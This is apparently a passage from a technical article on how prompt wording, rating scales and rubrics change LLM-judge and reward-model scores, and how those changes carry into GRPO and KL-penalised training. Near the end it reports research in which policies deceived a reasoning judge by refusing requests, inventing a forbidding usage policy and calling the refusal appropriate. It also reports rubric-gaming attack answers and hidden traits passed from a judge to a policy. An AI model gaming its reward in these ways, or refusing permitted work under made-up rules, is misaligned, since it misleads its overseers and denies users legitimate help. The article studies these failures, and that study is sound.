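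The same idea could apply to instructions. For a prompted reward model with a criterion p and an equivalent wording p̃, the penalty would be (r(x, y, p) − r(x, y, p̃))². The training data would also need pairs of criteria with different meanings, or the model might learn to ignore the criterion.

### Losses of confidence

Accuracy changes only when the preference reverses. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looked for smaller effects by measuring a reward model's confidence in the better answer, σ(r(better) − r(worse)). If a typing error lowers this confidence from 0.95 to 0.80, the model still prefers the better answer, but less strongly.

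For each pair of answers, the researchers subtracted the confidence after an alteration from the confidence before it. They then tested whether the average loss was larger than chance would produce. If the alteration has no systematic effect, a loss of 0.15 should be as likely as a gain of 0.15, so they randomly flipped the signs of the differences many times and counted how often the average was at least as extreme as the real one. The effect size is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses.

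The study tested 26 reward models, mostly classic ones, on five subsets of the benchmark RM-Bench. The table shows how many models had a significant loss of confidence on the chat subset.

| Alteration to the question | Models | Alteration to the answers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis and quotation marks | 2 | Greater length | 4 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 3 | Markdown structure | 9 |
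| Typing errors | 11 | Translation and Markdown structure | 11 |
| Random username | 12 | Synonyms | 20 |
| Random web link | 13 | Translation | 22 |

Zang and colleagues conclude that changing the style of the answers is riskier than adding noise to the questions. Style changes caused 66 significant losses and noise caused 41, but synonyms and translation account for 42 of the 66. Longer answers caused a significant loss in fewer models than a random web link. Across the other subsets, the models were steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

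A loss of confidence isn't always an error. If a user writes in English and both answers are in another language, they share a serious fault, and a smaller preference between them may be reasonable. The absence of a significant loss is weak evidence of robustness. Skywork-Reward 27B, which lost 15 points of accuracy on paraphrases in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, had no significant losses here. But its effect size for translation was 0.18, larger than some that the researchers marked as significant for other models. A correction for multiple tests may explain this.

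To see whether these losses of confidence matter in training, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with small losses and five with large ones. They used each to train one policy on clean data and another on altered data, then had GPT-5 compare the two. The larger a reward model's loss of confidence, the worse the policy trained on altered data did relative to the one trained on clean data (a rank correlation of −0.881). Choosing models from the two extremes probably makes this relationship look stronger than it would be among ordinary reward models.

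### The rating scale

A judge's scores may also change with the numbers on the scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent reasoning models rate the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521. They used four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1, and 0 to 100) and three levels of detail in the prompt. They converted every rating to the 1 to 7 scale and compared it with the average of 10 or 15 human ratings.

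Most judges' ratings were close to people's on average. The mean bias was 0.11 points in size, and only 7 percent of the combinations of model, scale and prompt were off by more than 0.3 points. Changing only the scale typically shifted the measured bias by 0.19 points for toxicity and 0.06 for sentiment, but the shift for toxicity was as large as 0.93 points.

The scale from −3 to 3 caused most of the differences in toxicity ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges treated its zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint between the least and most toxic sentences. A judge might give "The train leaves at noon" a 1 on the scale from 1 to 7, because it isn't toxic at all, but a 0 on the scale from −3 to 3, which converts to a 4. If a judge did this for one sentence in ten, the average would rise by 0.3 points. Sentiment has a natural neutral point, so treating zero as neutral doesn't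 distort sentiment ratings. Without this scale, toxicity ratings differed by only 0.07 points on average. Prompts that described each point on the scale also reduced the problem.

The judge may have interpreted both questions correctly, in which case the error is in the conversion between the scales. No single adjustment would correct the scores, because the judge could also give a 0 to a moderately toxic sentence.

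The finer scales had a slightly lower average error, at 0.44 points per sentence compared with 0.55 for the two seven-point scales. Some of this difference comes from rounding. If people's average rating is 3.5, a judge restricted to whole numbers will be off by at least half a point.

The choice of scale and prompt also affected which judge looked best. On toxicity, GLM-5.3 agreed most closely with people under four of the twelve combinations, but ranked ninth of ten judges under two others.

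### More detailed prompts

In a second task, the same ten models judged whether answers to 600 difficult exam questions were correct, given the reference answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared a minimal prompt with two longer ones, which added examples and more detailed rules. Accuracy averaged 96.5 percent and hardly changed with the prompt.

The kind of error judges made did change with the prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it passes a wrong answer. This differs from a change of intercept, which shifts scores overall. Leniency fell from 81.3 percent under the minimal prompt to 52.4 percent under the most detailed one, and nine of the ten models became stricter.

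The drop in leniency has a small effect on the verdicts. At 96.5 percent accuracy, a judge makes about 21 errors in 600 answers. With a leniency of 81.3 percent, it passes about 17 wrong answers and fails 4 right ones, compared with 11 and 10 at 52.4 percent. It therefore passes about 12 fewer answers in 600, which lowers the pass rate by 2 percentage points. That could matter to a developer whose model is close to a required pass rate, but it would hardly affect most comparisons.

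Changing the prompt's level of detail altered 2.5 percent of verdicts on average, slightly more than the 2.0 percent that changed when the models reasoned less before answering. Reasoning less had almost no effect on overall leniency, so those changes largely cancelled out, whereas detailed prompts mostly shifted verdicts in one direction.

The accuracy figures are less reliable because the judges helped produce the labels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as correct if at least 90 percent of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed on it. They labelled 553 of the 600 answers this way, so an error that nearly all the judges shared would count as a correct verdict. They labelled the other 47 answers by hand, and changing the level of detail altered 17.5 percent of the verdicts on those answers.

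The added rules may also have changed the criterion. The experiment used one set of correct labels for all three prompts, so its results can't show whether a judge became too strict or correctly applied a stricter rule.

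## How much variance comes from the framing

A change of scale that moves scores by 0.19 points matters if the texts differ by half a point, but hardly matters if they differ by four points. An excess flip rate counts changed verdicts without relating them to the size of those differences. Generalizability theory makes that comparison by splitting the variance of the scores into parts with different causes. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in a 1972 book on human test scores.

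The developer first decides what the scores should distinguish, such as the law firm's letters, and which framings are acceptable for scoring them. The framings in a study are then treated as a sample of all the acceptable framings, much as a pollster's respondents are treated as a sample of voters.

### Splitting a score

Suppose the firm's judge scores every letter under several framings and runs each prompt more than once. Each score is a sum:

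score = overall average + answer effect + framing effect + answer-by-framing effect + residual.

Say the overall average is 3.0. One letter averages 3.8 across the framings, so its answer effect is +0.8. Framing A is lenient and averages 3.2 over all the letters, so its framing effect is +0.2. Adding both effects to the overall average gives a predicted score of 4.0 for the letter under A. But over many runs the letter averages only 3.7 under A, so the answer-by-framing effect is −0.3. If a single run returns a 4, its residual is +0.3.

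The variance of each kind of effect is called a variance component. The framing component reflects differences in leniency, like shifts in the intercept. The answer-by-framing component reflects how much the letters' relative standing differs between framings, either because one framing has a weaker loading or because its scores respond to something else. The residual is the variation between identical reruns. One run per letter and framing isn't enough to separate the answer-by-framing component from the residual.

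In an invented example, the components are 0.50 for answers, 0.10 for framings, 0.15 for answer-by-framing and 0.25 for the residual. If the firm only ranks letters and scores them all under the same framings, differences in leniency affect every letter equally and drop out. The error is then 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40. Averaging over n framings, with one run each, divides it by n:

reliability for ranking = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.40/n).

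If the firm needs the score itself, for instance to compare it with a pass mark, leniency counts as error too:

reliability for absolute scores = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50/n).

Reruns of one prompt reduce only the residual, so they help much less than new framings do.

| Design | Ranking | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| One framing, one run | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| One framing, five runs | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| One framing, unlimited runs | 0.77 | 0.67 |
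| Five framings, one run each | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The gap between the two kinds of reliability also appears in real data, though from a study that varied the model rather than the framing. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven language models from different companies score 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk, using identical prompts. The models' average scores reached a reliability of 0.80 on ten measures for ranking the calls, but on only five for absolute scores.

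### How many prompts, models and runs

Kishore applies the theory to a larger, simulated case in which 120 learners of English each write to a professor to ask for more time. Three models rate how appropriate each request is. Each model rates every request five times with each of four versions of the rubric, which makes 7,200 ratings.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Responses | 67.5% |
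| Response-by-model | 9.5% |
| Run-to-run variation | 6.7% |
| Models | 4.8% |
| Response-by-prompt-by-model | 4.5% |
| Prompts | 3.3% |
| Response-by-prompt | 3.2% |
| Prompt-by-model | 0.5% |

From these components, Kishore projects the reliability of different designs:

| Prompts × models × runs | Ranking | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
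| 4 × 1 × 1 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Agreement across reruns of the same prompt and model was 0.91 to 0.94, which most researchers would consider excellent. The reliability of the same ratings is only 0.74 when other prompts and models count as equally acceptable. With four calls, using two prompts on each of two models worked better than using four prompts on one model.

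That advice suits a researcher who wants results that would hold for other models. A developer who will only use one model can count how that particular model rates each response as part of what the scores measure. On Kishore's components, the reliability for ranking is then 0.84 with one prompt and 0.96 with four. The prompt also matters more to this developer than its 3.3 percent alone would imply, because the four rows that involve the prompt add up to 11.5 percent of the variance, compared with 6.7 percent from reruns.

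### Studies in which the prompt's share is small

In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), 16 models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons under three kinds of prompt: a plain one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with extra information about the ratings. Hardy and Kim analyzed the variance in the squared differences between these ratings and estimates of how much each teacher's students had learned. In the median estimates, the prompt accounted for 2 percent of that variance and the model for 7 percent. They conclude that changing the model or the prompt is unlikely to bring ratings reliably closer to student learning.

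These are shares of the variance in error against an outside measure, so they aren't comparable with shares of the variance in scores. The 2 percent estimate for the prompt is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 58 percent, and it covers only effects that a prompt has on every model, rating task and transcript alike. The combination of model, prompt and transcript accounts for another 14 percent, and all the components that involve the prompt add up to about 24 percent, excluding the residual. Hardy and Kim recognise this instability and call prompting "brittle, not corrective".

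*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a similar pattern on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges rated 141 responses from four chatbots. The wording of the judging prompt alone contributed less than 0.5 percent of the variance of the average safety score, but the interaction between wording and judge contributed 12.4 percent. A wording that made one judge stricter must have had little effect on another or made it more lenient. These effects largely cancelled out across the panel, but they would not for a developer who uses a single judge.

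Mehrabi and colleagues report a more extreme version of this result. On mathematics, the prompting strategy alone explained 3.6 percent of the variance in scores, while its interaction with the judge explained 29.7 percent. So even if the prompt alone explains little of the variance in a study of many judges, it can still matter a lot for any one of them.

### Why the shares don't carry over

The prompt's share of the variance depends on which prompts the researchers sampled. A more varied set usually produces a larger share, even for the same judge. Choi and colleagues made only minor edits to their prompts, while other studies rewrote whole instructions. Messing puts prompts in the same set only if they share a rubric, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. By that rule, the plain and step-by-step prompts in Hardy and Kim's study belong to different sets, and so do pointwise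 and pairwise prompts.

The framing's share of the variance also depends on how much the answers differ. Suppose the firm's letters become more alike, so that the answer component falls from 0.50 to 0.10 while the other components stay the same. The framing's share then rises from 10 to 17 percent, and the reliability for ranking with one framing falls from 0.56 to 0.20, even though the judge is as sensitive to framing as before.

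Several studies show how large this effect can be:

- Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge that got 4.72 percent of checklist items wrong. A common reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed.
- Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had judges score chatbots on questions chosen to separate them. Differences between the chatbots made up 16.6 percent of the variance for a wide range of models, but only 1.9 percent for ten recent, strong ones.
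- The translation task that Mehrabi and colleagues used combined two datasets of human reference translations with a larger one of machine translations, which varied in quality. With the machine translations included, the interaction between judge and prompting strategy explained 1.7 percent of the variance, and without them, 11.4 percent.

A developer should therefore report the variance components as well as their shares of the total. In the invented example, the framing component of 0.10 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.32 points, which can be interpreted the same way even when the next batch of letters is more uniform.

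Even the variance components apply only to the format that produced them. Anand had the same judges score the same answers to MT-Bench questions twice, once with a generic rubric and a 0-to-5 scale, and once with the benchmark's own template, a 1-to-10 scale and some reference answers. The share of variance due to differences between the chatbots rose from 4.8 to 8.4 percent, so the developer's reliability estimates from the first format would have been wrong for the second.

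### What reruns and extra answers leave out

Rerunning one prompt doesn't measure how scores change with other phrasings. In a pilot by Zhu, a judge gave each of 20 answers the same score on both runs, so the rerun reliability was 1.000.

Making a judge more repeatable can increase the variance between wordings. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B choose between two answers on each of 40 items. They used 48 wordings of the instruction, showed the answers in both orders, and ran each combination four times. They measured the variance between wordings as the average squared distance between each wording's verdict probabilities and the average across all wordings.

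| Temperature | Pairs of reruns that disagree | Variance between wordings, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.4% | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.055 | 0.054 |

Lowering the temperature to zero almost eliminated disagreement between reruns, but the variance between wordings rose nearly fivefold. This is because the model always picks the more likely answer at temperature zero, however slight its preference. If answer A has a 55 percent chance under one wording and a 45 percent chance under another, the model will always choose A under the first and B under the second. Single verdicts under different wordings still agreed more often than before (71 percent of the time, up from 57), because there was less random noise. But the remaining disagreement came almost entirely from the wording, so averaging over reruns would not remove it.

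The uncorrected column hides the change because a few noisy runs make identical wordings look different. With K wordings, R runs per order and a rerun disagreement rate of C, the inflation is

C × (K − 1) / (2KR).

At temperature 1 this is 0.354 × 47/384, or 0.043, which is most of the uncorrected 0.055. As a check, Feng and colleagues labelled identical prompts as if they were different. With two runs each, the uncorrected variance was 0.041 and the corrected variance was −0.005, close to the true value of zero.

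Scoring more answers doesn't average out a framing's bias either, because a framing that favors one chatbot's style does so on every answer. Messing shows in simulations that confidence intervals that ignore the prompt and the judge become less trustworthy as the number of items grows, since they narrow around a value with the same error.

Estimating the variance between phrasings precisely takes more than three phrasings. Zhu simulated 200 studies, each with 210 answers and three phrasings, for a judge that never varied between reruns. The true variance between phrasings was about 0.175, and the estimates of it had a standard deviation of 0.183. The estimated reliability for absolute scores averaged 0.87, but the middle 90 percent of estimates ranged from 0.67 to 0.99.

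If the framing effects are normally distributed and there are many answers, the standard error of the framing component is about √(2/(n − 1)) times the component, where n is the number of phrasings. That is 100 percent of the component for three phrasings, 63 percent for six and 47 percent for ten. Kishore recommends six to ten, which improves the estimate but still leaves it rough.

The answer-by-framing component is easier to estimate than differences in leniency because every answer provides evidence about it. With four prompts, Kishore's 95 percent interval for the component runs from 0.041 to 0.068, while the interval for differences in leniency runs from 0.016 to 0.996. A developer can therefore learn a fair amount about ranking from a small study, but very little about absolute scores.

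### When averaging helps

Averaging works well when the framings share a construct and each adds its own irrelevant influence. In the earlier example, two prompts both measured clarity, but one was also affected by a letter's length and the other by its formality. Clarity accounts for 64 percent of the variance under either prompt, but 78 percent when the two are averaged. Anand found that averaging two or three judges reduced their disagreement about the chatbots almost exactly as the theory predicts.

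A bias that all the framings share remains after averaging. Kishore built a bias toward longer responses into the simulated ratings, and the average over four prompts and three models still favored them by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. Under the theory, this bias counts as a real difference between responses, so it raised the reliability. Shared error may also explain why combining models gave worse results in Hardy and Kim. For ratings of how well teachers dealt with students' mistakes, the typical rank correlation with student learning fell from about −0.15 for single models to −0.28 for weighted combinations.

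Another problem arises when the framings measure different things. Suppose three of the firm's five prompts lead the judge to score whether a patient reader could follow a letter, and two lead it to score whether the letter is clear at first sight. A dense but careful letter scores 4 under the first three and 2 under the others, for an average of 3.2. A mediocre letter that scores 3.2 under all five ties with it. The average measures neither quality, and the weight of each depends on how many paraphrases happened to suggest it. Training a reward model to give equal scores under all five prompts could build in the same unintended compromise.

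High reliability doesn't rule this out, since a blend can be perfectly stable. The firm can look for it before averaging by running each framing at least twice on the same few hundred letters. For every pair of framings, it then calculates

corrected correlation = correlation between A and B / √(rerun correlation of A × rerun correlation of B).

The corrected correlation estimates how well the two framings would agree without random noise. In the invented example, scores correlate at 0.56 between the two framings and at 0.72 between reruns of the same framing, so the corrected correlation is 0.77.

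The pattern of correlations across pairs matters more than the average. With six framings, all 15 pairs might have corrected correlations near 0.77, which suggests one shared construct with separate distortions that averaging will reduce. Or the framings might form two groups of three, with correlations of 0.95 within each group and 0.65 between them, in which case the firm has two constructs. In both cases, the average correlation is 0.77 and the reliability for ranking with all six framings is 0.88.

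If groups appear, someone should read the letters they disagree on most and look for a common feature, such as dense clauses. The prompt's author can then keep only the prompts that match the intended reading, or keep both readings as separate scores. Even if no groups appear, the firm needs human ratings or edited letters to detect an error common to every framing.

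## Which failures matter for ranking, pass marks and training

Suppose the law firm finds that two prompts it thought equivalent give the same letters different scores. Whether that matters depends on how the scores differ and what the firm does with them. If accuracy and tone are the only qualities that affect the score, we can write it as

r = t + k(a × accuracy + b × tone).

Here t is the judge's leniency, k is how widely it spreads its scores, and the weights a and b add up to 1. A rewording shifts the scale if it changes t, stretches it if it changes k, and alters the mixture of qualities the score reflects if it changes a and b.

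The table shows the effect of each change when a single framing scores every answer, k is positive and the scores contain no noise.

| What changes | Ranking | Fixed pass mark | Training with a penalty for leaving the starting model | Training on rewards standardised within a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | No effect | Answers cross the mark | No effect | No effect |
| k | No effect | Answers cross the mark, unless it equals t | Stronger or weaker training | No effect |
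| a and b | Order can reverse | Different answers pass | Different policy | Different policy |

### Pass marks and rankings

Write q for the weighted sum in the brackets. A letter passes a mark of c when r ≥ c, which means

q ≥ (c − t)/k.

Suppose the pass mark is 3.5 and q is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With t = 3 and k = 1, a letter needs a q of at least 0.5 to pass, and 31 percent of letters do. If a rewording lowers t to 2.4, the required q rises to 1.1 and 14 percent pass. If it halves k instead, the required q rises to 1.0 and 16 percent pass. The firm can undo either change by moving the pass mark, to 2.9 in the first case and 3.25 in the second, but only if it knows t and k. The loosened safety policy tested by Weng and colleagues shows how easily a threshold shift can decide whether a system passes.

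A model's average score is t + k × (its average q). The model with the higher average q therefore ranks first whatever t and k are, though the size of its lead depends on k.

### Why leniency drops out of training

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π₀. For each question, training looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(y) under π − β × KL(π, π₀).

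KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that π produces. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*.

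If we replace r with t + kq, the factor exp(t/β) multiplies the numerator and every term of Z, so it cancels. This holds even if t differs between questions, because Z is computed separately for each one. The spread k appears only in the ratio k/β, so halving k has the same effect as doubling β. For example, if k = 1, β = 0.5, and the starting policy gives equal probability to two answers with q values of 1 and 0, training raises the better answer's probability to 88 percent. Halving k lowers that to 73 percent, and halving β as well returns it to 88 percent.

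Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to one question and standardises their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. Rewards of 2, 3 and 4 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do rewards of 1.7, 2.2 and 2.7. *ViRA* (2026) includes a proof that adding a constant to a group's rewards or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the advantages, even if the constant and multiplier differ between groups.

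This protection depends on the GRPO variant. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026), so k matters again. Another option is to divide by a single scale for the whole batch of questions, but according to *ViRA*, this cancels k only if k is the same for every group. Ordinary GRPO therefore better protects a developer who scores different questions under different prompts.

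### When the weights change

Suppose one answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for tone, and another scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for tone. With weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for tone, the accurate answer wins by 0.8 to 0.2. If a rewording changes the weights to 0.3 and 0.7, the accurate answer loses by 0.3 to 0.7.

No choice of t and positive k can put these two answers back in order. A negative k would, but it would also place an answer that fails on both qualities above one that succeeds on both. Moving the pass mark doesn't help either, because any mark that passes the accurate answer now passes the inaccurate one too.

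In training, the effect is large. With equal starting probabilities, k = 1 and β = 0.2, the accurate answer ends at 95 percent under the first weights and 12 percent under the second. GRPO doesn't soften the reversal. In a group of four answers that also includes (1, 1) and (0, 0), the advantages are:

| Answer (accuracy, tone) | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.21 | 1.31 |
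| (1, 0) | 0.73 | −0.53 |
| (0, 1) | −0.73 | 0.53 |
| (0, 0) | −1.21 | −1.31 |

The two sets of rewards correlate at 0.61, but they push the policy in opposite directions on the two answers that involve a trade-off. An answer that is better on both qualities scores higher under any positive weights, so a test set in which the good answers are always better on both would not reveal the change in weights.

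A developer who has separate scores for accuracy and tone can repair some changes of this kind. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that rescaling a single criterion can reverse the order of two answers if GRPO standardises only the total. Standardising each criterion's scores within the group before adding them removes the problem. *GDPO* (2026) does the same and finds that it also preserves distinctions between combinations of rewards that GRPO merges. Neither method helps when the judge gives only an overall score, or when a good tone has already raised the accuracy score.

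### Where the cancellation fails

Real scales have a minimum and a maximum, and these limits can reverse a comparison of averages, as in the earlier example of a judge that never scored below 1. They can also affect training with GRPO. If the scale stops at 5, a prompt that is one point more lenient changes a group's scores from 3, 4 and 5 to 4, 5 and 5, so the middle answer gets as much reinforcement as the best one.

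If every answer in a group has the same score, the group gives GRPO no training signal. A smaller k makes this more likely when the judge reports whole numbers, because scores that used to differ can round to the same number. The weights can also cause ties. With equal weights, the accurate but rude answer and the polite but wrong one both score 0.5.

Noise makes k matter even when GRPO standardises the rewards. With the noise from the earlier example, halving k would raise the share of two-answer groups in which GRPO pushes the policy the wrong way from 8 to 24 percent. Standardising also gives tiny differences as much weight as large ones. By the formula in *ViRA*, if eleven of twelve answers get the same score and the other scores lower, its advantage is −3.3 whether it trails by two points or by 0.002.

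*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an example from recommendation systems in which the reward is the share of people who named an item. An item that one of 40 people named can receive the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. One training run diverged, but another proceeded normally once the researchers controlled answer length. They regard the example as a worst case.

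In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had one grader score the same groups of answers twice. Each answer's advantage depends on its group's average score and standard deviation, so a new score for one answer changed the advantages of the others. Some of the updates from the two scorings pointed partly in opposite directions.

A shift that differs between answers to the same question doesn't cancel either. Suppose a rewording adds 0.3 points to every answer with headings. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of such answers by e³, or about 20, on top of any effect of their quality. *QUBRIC* (2026) found this kind of effect after a change of judge, with the rubrics unchanged. A Claude Sonnet judge rewarded longer answers, and more of the policy's answers then hit the length limit.

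Pooling scores from different framings artificially shifts some answers' scores relative to others. If a group contains four equally good answers and a harsher prompt scores two of them 0.6 points lower, GRPO gives those two an advantage of −1 and the other two +1. Developers who vary the prompt should therefore use the same prompt, or the same set of prompts, for every answer in a group. The same applies to models on a leaderboard.

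Training also produces answers that were rare or absent when the developer compared the framings. Suppose one framing gives 5 extra points to a kind of answer that the starting policy produces once in 10,000 times. A sample of 1,000 answers would probably contain none. With β = 0.5, and answers otherwise equal in quality, training raises their share to 69 percent.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a similar divergence between judges. They trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, some with written reasoning and some without. This training greatly narrowed the difference in how well the two kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers. But policies trained with the non-reasoning judges earned rising rewards from those judges while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell.

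Policies trained with the reasoning judges also scored highly with the stronger judge, partly by deceiving it. They refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and declared the refusal appropriate. Liu and colleagues changed the judges rather than the framing, and they trained without a KL penalty. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that training with framings that agree on current answers will produce similar policies.

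### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N selection uses a judge to score several answers to one question and keeps the highest-scoring answer. Like training, it depends only on score differences between answers to the same question, so it is a way to look for harmful failures that takes less compute than training.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores supplied with the data. But choosing the highest-scoring answer achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

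The overall correlation of 0.47 looked better than the choices because most of the variance was between questions (74 percent for the judge's scores and 81 percent for the reference scores). Within questions, the correlation was only 0.27. These figures imply that about 0.41 of the 0.47 came from agreement on which questions had generally good answers, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same question.

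Coarse scores made it harder to choose between answers. The judge used only about 20 of the values from 0 to 100 and tied 67 percent of pairs. Landesberg then asked the same judge to compare 7,000 pairs directly. Ties fell from 60 to 4 percent, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21 to 61 percent. These totals were inflated by 500 easy pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful answer. But when the judge chose a winner in pairs that had tied under separate scoring despite different reference scores, it was right 78.5 percent of the time. Direct comparison did not keep its advantage in every stricter test with four answers.

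The study bears on framing only indirectly, because it never reworded an instruction, trained no policies, and took its four answers from models with different sizes or instructions rather than from one policy. But the same arithmetic applies to two framings. If 80 percent of the score variance under each framing comes from differences between questions, and the framings agree perfectly on those differences but correlate at only 0.5 within questions, the overall correlation is still 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A developer who plans to use the scores for selection or training should therefore compare framings within questions.

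### Different rubrics for the same task

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the rubric alone can determine if a dishonest answer wins. Each task supplies documents and a question they can't answer, such as the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19. One language model writes a rubric. Another reads it and writes an answer, the attack, designed to score as highly as possible. A judge scores the attack and an honest answer, and another model checks the attack against a list of permitted and forbidden claims. The rubric fails if the attack makes a forbidden claim and scores at least as high as the honest answer. In the ivermectin example, the rubric gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. The attack scored 100 and the honest answer 36.

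Across 150 tasks, the failure rate ranged from 8 to 26 percent, depending on the model that wrote the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote six rubrics for each of 45 especially difficult tasks. In 27 of these tasks, the attack succeeded under some rubrics and failed under others. A policy trained on one of those 27 tasks might learn to invent an answer or to admit that the evidence is missing, depending on which rubric the developer happened to use.

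These rubrics were each written from scratch rather than reworded from one original, so their criteria may have differed. Chance also played a part, because 3 of 22 tasks changed outcome when the researchers repeated the procedure under identical conditions. At that rate, six runs would produce mixed outcomes on at most about 17 of 45 tasks, which suggests that differences between the rubrics contributed. But 22 tasks are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and a true rate of 24 percent, which is compatible with the result, could account for all 27 tasks with mixed outcomes.

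The failure rates also depend on the checking model. Changing only that model, with 45 rubrics, attacks and sets of scores held fixed, moved the failure rate from 33 to 76 percent. The attacker only approximates training, since it can read the rubric, but a policy usually learns about the rubric only through rewards.

### Policies trained under different framings

No published experiment appears to have trained policies with the same judge under equivalent wordings of one instruction and then compared the policies. One obstacle is the number of training runs needed. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes separate training runs as the strongest test of a reward model but uses a tournament among eight answers instead for this reason. Shan and Shao suggest training against several plausible formulations of a rubric, which they call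 an open hypothesis.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which changed the format of the judgment. The researchers trained two small models with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with a fixed rubric. In the standard setup, the judge assessed each criterion in a separate call, writing a critique and then answering true or false. The researchers changed one of these features at a time. Two models, two judges and four test sets give 16 comparisons per change. A stronger model scored the trained policies from 0 to 1. The last column averages the differences between the published results.

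| Change from the standard setup | Comparisons with a higher score | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | 10 of 16 | +0.007 |
| Critique after the verdict | 12 of 16 | +0.009 |
| No critique | 8 of 16 | +0.003 |
| All criteria in one call | 6 of 16 | −0.008 |

The average effects were about one point in a hundred or less, but some individual effects were larger. With the smaller judge, putting the critique after the verdict raised one policy's score on science questions from 0.302 to 0.346, while the spread between repeated runs was 0.003 or less.

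Ties explain some of the pattern. Ratings reduced ties in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, while scoring all criteria in one call left more groups with no differences to learn from. The judge's accuracy explains the pattern less well. With the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings matched the reference verdicts less often than true-or-false answers did, yet the policies trained on ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons.

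The smaller judge also became more permissive when it scored all criteria together, especially on those in the early and middle parts of the rubric. If nearly every answer passes a criterion, that criterion no longer helps distinguish between answers, so the effective weights change even though the written ones don't. We can't tell from the test scores whether this happened, because two policies can reach the same average when one has learned accuracy and the other tone.

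In a related comparison of answer formats, *Judging the Judges* found that continuous ratings produced higher training rewards earlier than hard ratings did. Each run measured reward with its own type of rating, so the higher rewards don't show which policy was better.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) kept the judge's instruction the same and changed how its verdicts combine into a reward. The usual method adds up the points for each satisfied criterion. The paper's method estimates the overall quality that best explains the pattern of passes and failures, so two answers with equal points can receive different rewards. The policy trained with this method satisfied 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than the policy trained with the usual one, averaged over four datasets. But that measure counts all criteria equally, whereas the usual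 method trains for weighted points, and each condition had only one training run. This is therefore modest evidence that changing the effective weights alters what a policy learns.

A policy may also pick up traits that the developer never asked the judge to reward. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hidden traits can pass from a judge to a policy through the scores. In one set of runs that used judges with a persona, this happened even though the policy's KL divergence from its starting point was only 0.089. A KL penalty would offer little protection against traits that a policy can pick up with so little change.

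Developers can check for problems before paying for a training run by adapting the test that Huang and colleagues used for noise. They would score the same groups of answers under two framings, standardise the scores within each group, and count how often an answer's advantage changes sign. They would then compare that count with the count from reruns of a single framing. Repeating the check on answers from partway through training would help catch differences that appear only after the policy has changed.
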